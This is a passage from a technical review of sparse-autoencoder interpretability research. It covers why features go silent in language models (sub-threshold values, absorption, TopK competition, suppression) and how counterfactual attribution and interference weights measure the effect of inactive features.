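Two results from Engels and colleagues give some indication of how much thresholds contribute to the nonlinear part of the error. The nonlinear part decreased as L0 rose, which would happen if allowing more active features let in some of the faint values. They also kept a dictionary's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search algorithm that looked for a better set of the same number of active features. This reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so choosing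 the wrong features for a given L0 is a minor cause of the error. The experiment didn't raise L0, so it doesn't measure how much error comes from limiting the number of active features.

The missing concepts are no easier to count. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts. A BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the concepts. As in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, good reconstruction didn't require the right directions, so the size of the error is a poor guide to how many concepts a dictionary lacks. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can also have the right decoder direction but an encoder that never activates it when the concept is present. The decoder then contains the concept, but the feature's value isn't necessarily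 close to the threshold.

A third complication is that one behaviour may involve many faint values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised dictionary that contains every direction needed to describe a model's reasoning. A recurring cue, such as the word "wait", can still account for much of the description, because a single feature captures it with little penalty. The rest of the reasoning is spread over many small coordinates, each with its own penalty.

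For example, an activation might contain 25 directions at right angles to each other, each with a value of 0.2. With a penalty of 0.25 per active feature, activating any one of them reduces squared error by only 0.04, so the dictionary drops them all. The dropped components add up to a vector of length 1, more than twice as long as the faint component in the two-feature example. This happens even though the dictionary isn't missing any concept and no single sub-threshold value looks important.

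There is no reliable figure for the share of reconstruction error that thresholds cause. One could estimate it by keeping a dictionary's decoder fixed, gradually allowing more active features, and measuring how quickly the error falls. The experiment would need a control that adds directions unrelated to the model's concepts, because 16,384 directions in a space of fewer than 5,000 dimensions can reconstruct anything once enough are active. The result would be informative only if the error fell faster than in the control.

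### Removing the error from a circuit

The loss measurements average over all kinds of text. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a 2025 LessWrong post from an AI Safety Camp project, instead followed the error through one task in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun. The project used a circuit of features and error terms from dictionaries at every layer. It scored the circuit on a scale where 0 is the performance with every node set to its average value and 1 is the full model's performance.

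Setting the residual stream's error terms at the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the score to 0.13. The researchers then kept the errors at their averages and restored features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values. Restoring about 25 features raised the score to roughly 0.8, though the researchers had hoped that a single feature for plural subjects would be enough.

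Most of the error's effect on this task therefore seems to pass through features that become active later. The researchers favour the explanation that the model builds some features gradually across several layers and the dictionaries fail to detect the intermediate steps. They also consider two other explanations, concepts missing from the dictionaries and redundant older versions of features that the dictionaries do represent.

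In the comments, a reader suggested a less interesting explanation. Without the error, the state may be so unlike anything the model normally produces that later layers fail to compute the features. But the errors also seem to contain information about grammatical number, which counts against this being the full explanation. When the researchers swapped in error terms from a prompt with the other number, the score of the other verb form rose.

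The researchers ask in the post why a dozen dictionaries in a row would all miss something as common as verb agreement. One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that the plural signal is too weak to pass a feature's threshold until the model strengthens it around layer 18. If so, the error terms in earlier layers should have a consistent positive component along a plural feature's direction on plural prompts. Finding this component would be much better evidence about sub-threshold values than the effect of removing whole error terms.

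### How later layers respond to small changes

A sub-threshold value can reach later layers and still have little effect, because a language model's output typically stays almost the same when its activations change slightly, and begins to change only as the difference grows. Researchers call the range where the output stays nearly constant an activation plateau.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how Llama, OLMo and Qwen models tolerate changes to their internal states. They rotated a state away from its original direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The output changed slowly near states from real text and fastest at around 90 degrees of rotation. Artificial states also grew more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. The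 researchers interpret this as error correction, in which later layers move a disturbed state back towards a normal one.

In the two-feature example, the faint component turns the state by less than 5 degrees. If real sub-threshold values are similarly small, most of them probably fall on the plateau, which favours treating them as noise. However, error correction would help the model only if it removed interference and preserved signals, and a plateau that flattened every small change equally would also erase faint concepts.

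Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the direction of a change matters. They rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction until the response near the end of the model passed a set level. Then they did the same with mixtures of two directions. If a and b are the sizes of the change along each direction, and a* and b* are the sizes needed when each acts alone, the points at which the response passed that level fit the curve

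$$\left(\frac{a}{a^*}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{b^*}\right)^p = 1$$

When p is 2, a change along a mixture of two directions has the same effect as an equally large change along either one alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction. When p is larger, the mixed change must be larger to have the same effect, so the model is more sensitive to the individual directions than to mixtures of them.

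| Directions | Mean p | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that vary in one concept | 2.42 | 6% |
| Decoder directions of the most active SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 1% |

The last column follows from the curve if the two directions are equally sensitive. The result for concept directions held up in six models and at several layers, and it is the best evidence that models treat such directions differently from arbitrary ones. But an advantage of 4% or 6% is too small for later layers to separate faint concepts cleanly from interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's own and that the real advantage is probably larger. In a toy network where they knew the true directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, an advantage of 12% to 15%. When they rotated those directions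 to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

The experiment provides limited evidence about sub-threshold values. Its SAE directions came from the 33 most active features, not from inactive ones. The chosen response level was also half the maximum that the less effective direction could produce, so the results describe changes large enough to leave the plateau.

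Lee and Heimersheim tested features at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that were alive but inactive throughout the current text. They added the features' decoder directions to the state and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. These directions had more effect than uniformly random ones. Whether they also had more effect than the more realistic random directions depended on the type of dictionary and its L0. Features from sparser dictionaries had more effect.

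This shows that the model can respond to an inactive feature's direction, but adding to a direction can have a different effect from removing what is already there. In the two-feature example, adding another 0.4 along d₁ raises the later neuron's output from 0.2 to 1.4, while removing the original 0.4 lowers it from 0.2 to 0. In real models, removal can have the larger effect. Lee and Heimersheim cite an Anthropic experiment in which removing an active feature had a much greater effect than doubling it.

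*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the damage from removing features that respond to one particular token in Gemma 2 2B with the damage from removing other features of similar activation on the same inputs. The difference was less consistent when the features were weakly active. On a scale from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1 (removing the single-token feature always did more damage), the result was 0.27 to 0.43 for the weakest quarter of activations and 0.69 to 0.83 for the strongest quarter.

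The advantage shrinks as activations get weaker but doesn't vanish among the weakest. If the trend continues below the dictionary's threshold, values there would also have a small effect. This is a guess, because the study included only activations that had passed the threshold, and values just below it may contain a much larger share of interference.

### Testing a sub-threshold value directly

A direct test would remove only the sub-threshold component along one feature's direction and measure the change in the output. For an inactive feature with decoder direction d of length 1, the edited state is

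$$x' = x - \big(d \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\,d$$

This subtracts the corrected reading instead of the raw pre-activation. In the first case above, it removes 0.4·d₁ and switches off the later neuron. In the second case, it removes nothing, because feature 2 already accounts for the reading. Subtracting the raw 0.4 in the second case would damage the model's representation of concept 2, and the damage would look like an effect of removing concept 1.

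The next step is to subtract vectors of the same length in random directions and compare the changes in next-token probabilities. The random directions should vary as real states do, since Lee and Heimersheim showed that uniformly random ones make almost any direction look important. Each effect would probably be tiny, so the comparison would need many tokens and features.

If removing the sub-threshold value has a larger effect than the control, that would show that the direction matters, but not that the value acts as a weak version of the feature. To show the latter, the removal would also have to lower the scores of the tokens that the feature promotes when active. Repeating the test at several distances below the threshold would show whether the effect fades gradually or stops abruptly.

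A null result would be harder to interpret. Other parts of the model sometimes compensate for a removal, which hides its effect. A ReLU can also hide an effect. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an intervention in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because the output ReLU cut it off. Removing directions one at a time would also miss cases like the 25 faint directions, which matter only as a group. Researchers would have to choose such groups in advance, because the inactive features of a large dictionary usually span the whole space, and removing everything along all of them would remove the entire error term.

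No published study seems to have run this whole test, though parts of it have been run. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared removing or doubling a feature in a four-layer model with other changes of equal size, and found that features have more influence than chance would predict. The experiment used only inputs on which the feature was active.

The closest recent work is *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026), which studied features that stay active over long stretches of text. Removing these features' directions from the model's states, including at tokens where the features were inactive, made the states at distant tokens less similar to one another. Removing a feature that doesn't persist had no such effect. However, the edit also removed the features' active values, and the paper measured similarity between states rather than the model's predictions. Restricting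 the edit to tokens where the feature is below threshold, and measuring next-token probabilities, would provide most of the direct test.

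## Whether silent features are undriven, displaced or suppressed

Whether or not a sub-threshold value affects later layers, it might help explain why its feature is off. The individual contributions to the pre-activation sometimes show whether the feature is undriven, displaced or suppressed, but the pre-activation alone can't.

### How a pre-activation splits into contributions

Attention, normalisation and MLP layers are all nonlinear, so there is generally no unique way to divide a feature's pre-activation among its causes. Circuit tracing avoids this problem with the replacement model described earlier, which holds attention and normalisation fixed for one input. *DifFRACT* applies the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over several steps. The pre-activation h of any feature is then an exact sum:

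$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\,v_i + \sum_j \text{error}_j + \sum_k \text{input}_k$$

Here f is an earlier feature's activation and v is its virtual weight on the target feature. The errors come from the transcoders, and the inputs are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and of the noisy image. The constant b combines the target's bias with other terms that don't depend on which features are active.

*DifFRACT* decomposes a feature's pre-activation instead of its activation, because an inactive feature's activation is zero, which leaves nothing to divide. The pre-activation is a sum of contributions that remains exact and informative even when the feature is inactive. A single backward pass gives every contribution to a chosen feature, whether or not it fires.

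Part of the sum has no interpretation. In the finished graphs for image features, earlier features account for 46% of the pre-activation (excluding b), errors for 30% and inputs for 12%. The method drops the rest as small contributions. For text features, earlier features account for 84%.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides one kind of suppression. If a feature keeps another one off by drawing attention away from the token that would have driven it, the second feature receives less positive input. It then looks undriven, because the sum contains no negative contribution from the first.

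A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream allows a coarser split without transcoders. The residual stream is a running sum, so its dot product with a feature's encoder direction divides exactly into one part from the token's embedding and one from each attention and MLP layer so far. This shows which layer pushed the feature down, but not which earlier feature was responsible.

### Two features with the same pre-activation

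A suppressed feature and an undriven one can have the same pre-activation, as an earlier example showed. The first two rows of the table below show such a pair with a bias added. Every feature in the table has a threshold of 0.5. Without its negative input, the first feature would fire at 5.7. The second has no negative input and would need a positive input of more than 0.8 to fire.

A strongly negative pre-activation is just as ambiguous. In the table, three features share a value of −5.3 for different reasons.

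| Feature | Positive input | Negative input | Bias | Pre-activation | Without the negative input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | +6.0 | −5.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 5.7 (fires) |
| Undriven | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 (off) |
| Suppressed | +6.0 | −11.0 | −0.3 | −5.3 | 5.7 (fires) |
| Inhibited, but also undriven | +0.5 | −5.5 | −0.3 | −5.3 | 0.2 (off) |
| Undriven, with a low bias | +0.5 | 0 | −5.8 | −5.3 | −5.3 (off) |

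The fourth feature receives a large negative input but would be off anyway. Something similar may happen in FLUX.1 when the prompt asks for a dog. One of the suppressor features in *DifFRACT* is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges into features for cats. Inverting this feature alone produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one, and a combined intervention produced 13. So the inhibition seems real, but removing it isn't enough to produce a cat. These results come from finished images, so they don't show whether the cat features stayed off or fired with too little effect.

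In another example from the paper, a text feature for roundness is active on "a bicycle with round wheels", but the size of its pre-activation drops below 1 on "a bicycle with square wheels". The word "square" could have pushed the feature down, or the feature could have lost the input it got from "round", and telling which would require the separate contributions to the pre-activation.

### What adjectives do to a noun's features

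The largest study of features that switch off between closely matched inputs is *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026). It starts from the expectation that adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate more features without switching off any that were active on "shovel" alone, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

They first checked that autoencoders can behave this way. In artificial data with up to 100 independent concepts in 50 dimensions, they compared the features active for two concepts together with those active for either concept alone. The overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

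For the main experiment, they wrote 200 sequences of phrases. Each sequence started with a noun alone and added adjectives in front of it one at a time, up to five. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and compared the features active on the noun's tokens. If 60 features are active on "shovel" and 24 of those are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 40%.

Losses of active features were typically between 20% and 60%. They were smaller in early layers and, with one adjective, levelled off at around 50% in deep layers. Going from one adjective to five increased the loss by roughly 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually removed the most features, and each later one removed fewer of those still active.

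Some of this loss may be correct behaviour. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a". Adding an adjective separates them, so a feature for a noun that directly follows an article should switch off. This would help to explain why the first adjective matters most, although Bolik and colleagues suggest that this adjective changes how the model represents the whole phrase. They also had a language model write descriptions of the features and tested how well these predicted when each feature fires. The lost features scored lower than the surviving ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group.

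Bolik and colleagues then looked for the lost features in earlier layers. They took the dictionary for the layer where a feature was missing and ran it on the model's states at all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, few of the features lost in early layers had been active in an earlier layer. The share rose to about 60% for features lost in the middle layers, then fell. Most of these previously active features had been active on the noun itself, not just elsewhere in the phrase. Because the dictionary was trained on a single layer, its readings of other layers are less reliable.

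Finally, they sorted the lost features by pre-activation. They called a value near zero if it lay between −θ and +θ, and negative if it lay below −θ. For the Gemma dictionaries, θ was each feature's own JumpReLU threshold. For the other dictionaries, which had no threshold suitable for this, they set θ to 0.1.

In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the previously active features were near zero at the noun and only a few were negative, but the results differed in the other models.

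| Model | Dictionaries | Lost features active in an earlier layer | Pre-activations of those features at the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU, 16,000 or 262,000 features | Peak of 50% to 80%, in the middle layers | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK, 32,000 or 128,000 | Peak of 50% to 80%, in the middle layers | Mostly neither |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK-style, 32,000 or 128,000 | About 40% in all layers | More near zero than negative |
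| Mistral-7B | ReLU, 65,000, for a few layers | About 80% | Almost all negative |

Features that had never been active before were harder to classify. Few stayed negative throughout the earlier layers, and in several models many stayed near zero at the noun.

### Whether the lost features were removed or suppressed

Bolik and colleagues interpret the 80% figure as evidence that the features were removed, not suppressed by a negative component. But a near-zero pre-activation rules out only a large surplus of negative input, since a large negative input can still cancel an equally large positive one. For example, the two features with a pre-activation of 0.2 both count as near zero because their threshold is 0.5, yet one of them receives a contribution of −5.5.

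For the previously active features, cancellation is the more likely explanation. Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so if a feature fires after one layer and is near zero after a later one, the layers between must have contributed negative input. For example, if a shovel feature reads 3.0 on the noun in "yellow shovel" after layer 5 and 0.2 after layer 10, layers 6 to 10 must together have contributed −2.8. This assumes that both readings come from the same token and the same encoder, and that the state is not rescaled in between.

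This negative input may have causes other than purposeful inhibition. A layer may have erased information that the model had finished using, or written something unrelated that overlaps with the feature's encoder direction. The coarse split by layer would show where the drop occurred, and tracing with transcoders could identify the features that caused it. Features that never fired in an earlier layer are more likely to be undriven, because the model had no earlier activation to cancel.

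Bolik and colleagues tested whether accidental overlap could explain why features switch off when an adjective is added. They took the model's state on the bare noun and added a random mixture of up to 2,000 decoder directions, scaled to the same length as the state. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive coefficients switched off about as many features as real adjectives did. But only the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. In the other three models, mixtures of every kind caused heavy losses. They conclude that interference may contribute but isn't enough to explain the losses. The simulation is also only a rough approximation of an adjective, since it adds so many unrelated directions at once.

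The two exceptions in the table may be due more to the activation functions than to the models. In Mistral-7B's ReLU dictionaries, a lost feature could count as near zero only if its value fell between −0.1 and 0, and almost any other value counted as negative. A lost JumpReLU feature can count as near zero anywhere from −θ to +θ.

The cut-off of 0.1 also has a weak basis. Bolik and colleagues chose it from an estimate of how many directions fit into n dimensions if every pair is at least an angle φ apart:

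$$A(n,\varphi) \approx \left(\frac{1}{\sin\varphi}\right)^{n}$$

The logarithm of this number rises steeply when φ is very small and then flattens out, and Bolik and colleagues placed the cut-off near the bend. But directions 0.1 radians apart are less than 6 degrees from parallel, whereas the cut-off was meant to identify nearly perpendicular ones. Ignoring biases, a pre-activation is also a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of the state and the encoder direction as well as the angle between them. If the state has a length of 100 and the encoder direction a length of 1, a pre-activation of 0.1 puts them within 0.06 degrees of perpendicular. Bolik and colleagues call the cut-off value pragmatic, and a different one could considerably change the shares for the models that use it.

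### Competition under TopK

A feature in a TopK dictionary can be off even when its pre-activation is large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this must happen whenever an input contains more than k of the concepts the dictionary represents, because at least one of those concepts is then left out.

In the extreme case, a feature loses on every input. Simon and colleagues describe how this happens when a few underlying signals drive most of the pre-activations. Suppose one feature reads 3, 2 and 1 on three inputs and another reads 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The second feature follows the same pattern at half the size, so it peaks exactly when the first one does and never outranks it. What matters is how much a feature's pre-activation varies between inputs:

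$$\text{variance of } z_i = w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_i$$

where w is the feature's encoder direction and Σ is the covariance of the model's states. In a dictionary for Evo1, the genomic model mentioned earlier, 79% of features were dead because they never won a place and 17% because they never rose above zero. Subtracting the average state still left more than 70% of the features without a place. The features that did fire had a median variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

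Outranking is the only form of displacement that a pre-activation can show directly. If a feature's pre-activation is clearly positive but below the k-th largest, the feature was outranked, and raising k far enough would switch it on.

The GPT-2 results fit this explanation. A lost feature that is neither near zero nor negative must have a pre-activation above 0.1, at least for single-token nouns. A TopK feature with such a value is off only because other features ranked higher. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that a TopK dictionary can't meet their expectation anyway, because each feature an adjective adds must displace another. If 32 features can be active at once, five new features on the noun would cause a loss of at least 16%.

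Competition can't explain the losses in Gemma, however. Those dictionaries apply fixed thresholds after training, so a feature can become active without displacing any other.

### Feature absorption

Displacement can also be built into the directions a dictionary learns. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* while studying features for the first letter of a word. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words starting with S fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead.

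The general feature was silent even though the model still represented the first letter and was using it. The "short" feature's decoder direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. This was about a fifth of the general feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less able to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed that component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

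A short derivation shows why training produces this. Let g be the direction of a general concept and s the direction of a specific one that never occurs without it. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The amount of absorption, δ, runs from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | g − δs | g |
| Specific feature | s | s + δg |

When only the general concept is present, the state is g. The general feature has an activation of 1 and the specific one is off. When both are present, the state is g + s, and the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is

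$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$$

which is perfect for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, however, so an L1 penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the general feature is completely off. A penalty on the number of active features also rewards switching it off, since one feature then does the work of two.

On artificial data, autoencoders recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but when one concept occurred only together with another, they learned the pattern in the table. A BatchTopK autoencoder with no sparsity penalty learned this pattern too, because leaving the general feature off allowed another feature to be active.

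The general feature's pre-activation is exactly 1 − 1 = 0 under full absorption and slightly higher under partial absorption. In one experiment, the general concept varied in strength while the specific one was present. At strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, the general feature's activations were 0.22, 0.12 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, all three would count as off. The values of 0.22 and 0.12 would then come from a concept present at full or nearly full strength, not from a faint concept or from interference.

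Absorption can also make a feature look suppressed in the decomposition when the model hasn't inhibited anything. In the example with full absorption, the general feature receives +1 from its own concept and −1 from the specific one. It would fire without the −1, so it counts as suppressed by that test, but the −1 exists only because the dictionary's encoder subtracts the specific concept. Telling absorption from suppression by the model requires checking whether the general concept is still in the state.

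Chanin and colleagues based their measure of absorption on this check. They trained a linear classifier on the model's states to recognise each first letter, then looked for words it classified correctly even though all the features for that letter were off. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction was at least slightly similar to the classifier's. All the dictionaries they tested showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

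The measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature still fires weakly. It also fails in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has moved the first-letter information to the final token, so changing the word's own state has little effect.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing dictionaries, added ways to detect partial absorption and absorption by several features. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it also stopped relying on interventions. It measures how much each active feature contributes along the classifier's direction. In a version that Chanin and colleagues had proposed, the share of feature i is

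$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

where f is its activation, d its decoder direction, x the model's state and p the classifier's direction. This works in every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses what the feature contributes.

### Whether absorption explains the lost noun features

Absorption would produce near-zero values like those in the noun study. A yellow shovel is always a shovel, so the two concepts form the kind of hierarchy in which absorption can occur. If a dictionary has a feature for the more specific concept, the general feature could switch off at the noun with a pre-activation close to zero. The general feature could also have fired in earlier layers, before the model combined the adjective with the noun.

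Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. Their Gemma dictionaries used Matryoshka training, which requires the first few features to reconstruct the state on their own, then progressively larger groups. This encourages the dictionary to keep general features intact and is known to reduce absorption. They argue that if absorption caused most of the losses, these dictionaries should have behaved differently from the others, but the overall trends were similar.

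This comparison is weak because all the Gemma dictionaries used Matryoshka training and none of the others did, so the effects of the training method cannot be separated from differences between the models. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but does not eliminate it. Similar loss rates could also have different causes, such as absorption in one dictionary and TopK competition in another.

The experiment on artificial data isn't evidence against absorption either, because its concepts occurred independently, and Chanin and colleagues found no absorption under those conditions.

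A better argument against absorption is that many of the phrases are ordinary combinations of a noun with a colour, size or condition. A dictionary of 16,000 features has no room for thousands of features as specific as "yellow shovel". Broader features, such as one for coloured objects, could still absorb a noun's features, but they seem less likely to absorb half of them.

Comparing dictionaries of the same model would be more informative. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, and the Gemma dictionaries come in two widths and up to three levels of sparsity for the same layer. If absorption is the main cause, the loss should be greatest in the dictionaries with 262,000 features and the lowest L0. Bolik and colleagues describe the trends as broadly consistent across these variants, which is weak evidence against absorption as the main cause, but they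 don't use the comparison to test this.

The usual measure of absorption needs a labelled concept and a classifier, and most lost features have neither. The encoder and decoder directions could be used instead. In the derivation above, adding the specific concept lowers the encoder's reading from 1 to 0, while the state's projection on the decoder direction, g, stays at 1. One could therefore compare both values for each lost feature with and without the adjective. If the encoder's reading drops but the projection holds steady, the feature was probably displaced. If both drop, the model represents the concept less strongly at that point. Interference from the adjective would add noise to the result for any single feature, so the comparison would need many features and a control that measures how much adjectives change projections on unrelated directions.

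## How to measure the effect of a feature that was switched off

Splitting a pre-activation into contributions can show what kept a feature off, but not how much its absence affected the model's output. To measure that effect, we must estimate how active the feature would have been without the suppressor, and then how the output would have changed. Many standard tools skip these estimates and score complete suppression as zero.

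### Why complete suppression scores zero

Attribution methods usually rely on gradients, which measure how an output responds to a very small change. A very small change to an inactive feature's pre-activation doesn't affect the output. The suppressed feature in the earlier table has a pre-activation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 and a negative contribution of −5.5. Raising the pre-activation to 0.21 leaves the feature off, so the gradient through it is zero, but removing the negative contribution would raise the pre-activation to 5.7 and make the feature fire.

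Attribution graphs have the same gap because they list only active features. So do the scores that researchers use to summarise connections over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues use two such scores, expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted version (TWERA). For a source feature i and a target feature j, they are

$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big] \qquad\qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

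where V is the virtual weight, a is an activation, and the term in bold is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Both averages count only tokens on which the source and the target fire together.

Suppose the source fires at 2 on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and the target would fire at 4 on each of those 100 tokens if nothing inhibited it. The table compares a weak negative weight with a strong one.

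| Virtual weight | Target's activation with the source | Without the source | ERA | True average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| −3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |

The stronger connection has twice the effect, but its score and its TWERA are both zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA, like attribution in general, handles inhibition badly.

### Why researchers filter the weights at all

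Unfiltered virtual weights would include the strong negative connection, but also a great many meaningless ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when a model packs many features into few dimensions, it also has to pack the weights between them. This creates interference weights, which are connections that exist because of the packing and don't help the model. One way to define them is as the difference between the weights the model has and the ones it would have with unlimited room. Another is as the weights that can be removed without making the model's predictions worse.

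The first toy network had to pass 100 concepts through 20 dimensions and reproduce them unchanged. It was trained twice, from different random starting points. The weights needed for the task were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The two kinds of weights also differed in size in this network. In a more realistic network, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, their sizes overlapped, so discarding small weights wouldn't have separated them.

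Another variant, which bears directly on inhibition, had two groups of 100 concepts, and concepts from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within each group, and some were very large and negative. A network that only has to reproduce its input doesn't need connections between different concepts. A strong negative weight between features that never fire together can therefore be either effective suppression or a harmless by-product of packing. Keeping only the weights between features that fire together removes both. Telling them apart requires checking whether the target would fire without the source.

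### Recomputing the feature without its suppressor

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) answer that question directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They subtract the source's contribution from the target's pre-activation, apply the activation function again, and compare the result with the actual activation:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w)$$

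The target's activation is f, its pre-activation is f_pre, the source's activation is s, and the virtual weight is w. The usual linear estimate is s·w when the target is active and zero when it isn't. The made-up examples below all use a threshold of 0.5.

| Target feature | Pre-activation | Source's contribution | Pre-activation without it | Linear estimate | Counterfactual Δf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
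| Suppressed | 0.2 | −5.5 | 5.7 | 0 | −5.7 |
| Weakened but still active | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Active because of the source | 0.6 | +5.0 | −4.4 | +5.0 | +0.6 |
| Inhibited, but also undriven | −5.3 | −5.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Held down by two equal suppressors | −5.3 | −5.5 (one of two) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Just below the threshold | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |

For the suppressed feature, the counterfactual estimate is −5.7 instead of zero. It is slightly larger in magnitude than the contribution because removing the source would raise the feature from 0 to 5.7, which includes the 0.2 that the activation function had discarded. The estimate also corrects some positive contributions. In the third row, the source contributes 5.0 to a feature that fires at 0.6, so removing the source can't lower the activation by more than 0.6.

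The last two rows show the formula's weaknesses. When two suppressors are each strong enough to keep a feature off, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing them together would make the feature fire at 5.7. Near the threshold, the formula overstates small contributions. A contribution of −0.02, which could easily be interference, scores −0.51 because removing it lifts the feature just over the threshold. If 25 sources each contribute −0.02, each gets that score, although together they contribute only −0.5. The contribution is therefore worth reporting beside Δf, since a large Δf from a tiny contribution mostly reflects the dictionary's threshold.

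The change in activation still has to be converted into an effect on the output. If v lists how much one unit of the feature adds to the score of each possible next token, the source changes those scores by v·Δf. Turner and colleagues estimate how far this moves the predictions with

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\,\text{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

where the variance weights each token by its predicted probability p. A feature that raises every token's score equally has no variance and no effect, because only differences between scores matter. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions with and without the connection. Its unit is the nat, in which researchers also measure a model's loss.

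Suppose the suppressed feature raises the score of one token by 0.5 per unit, and that token currently has a probability of 20%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04. With a Δf of −5.7, the formula gives about 0.65 nats, while the linear estimate gives zero. The exact divergence is 0.88 nats, so the formula is only rough for a change this large, but it is much closer than the linear estimate.

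### Testing the measure in a one-layer transformer

Turner and colleagues applied this measure to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

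They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness, defined above, measures how much a weight moves the predictions, in any direction. Helpfulness is the average change in the loss from removing the weight. It is positive if the loss rises, meaning the weight was improving the predictions, and negative if the loss falls. They estimated effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens. Doing the same for helpfulness would have taken too much computation, so they measured it for samples of weights, using a billion tokens in the main sample.

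The line-break feature described earlier, which other whitespace tokens inhibit, shows why the counterfactual version is useful. Sorting the feature's incoming weights by size is misleading, because the largest positive ones come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, which almost cancels this direct effect. The net effect is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. The weight from the line-break token itself is positive but small, so it is easy to miss among the many others.

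Sorting by effectiveness instead puts the line-break token and the inhibiting whitespace tokens at the top, and their weights are also the most helpful. A linear estimate would miss most of the effect of the negative weights, because it assigns them zero effect on the tokens where they keep the feature off.

The effectiveness scores of all 331 million weights sum to 3.62 for positive weights and 1.59 for negative ones, so negative weights make up about 31% of the total. This isn't the share of the model's behavior that suppressed features account for, because the total includes weights that go straight to the output, where a negative weight lowers a token's score without switching off any feature. Weights into features were generally less effective than weights into outputs. Each score also measures the effect of removing one weight at a time, so their sum isn't the effect of removing them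 all.

Pruning better shows whether the most effective weights are the ones that matter. The researchers removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats per token before pruning.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

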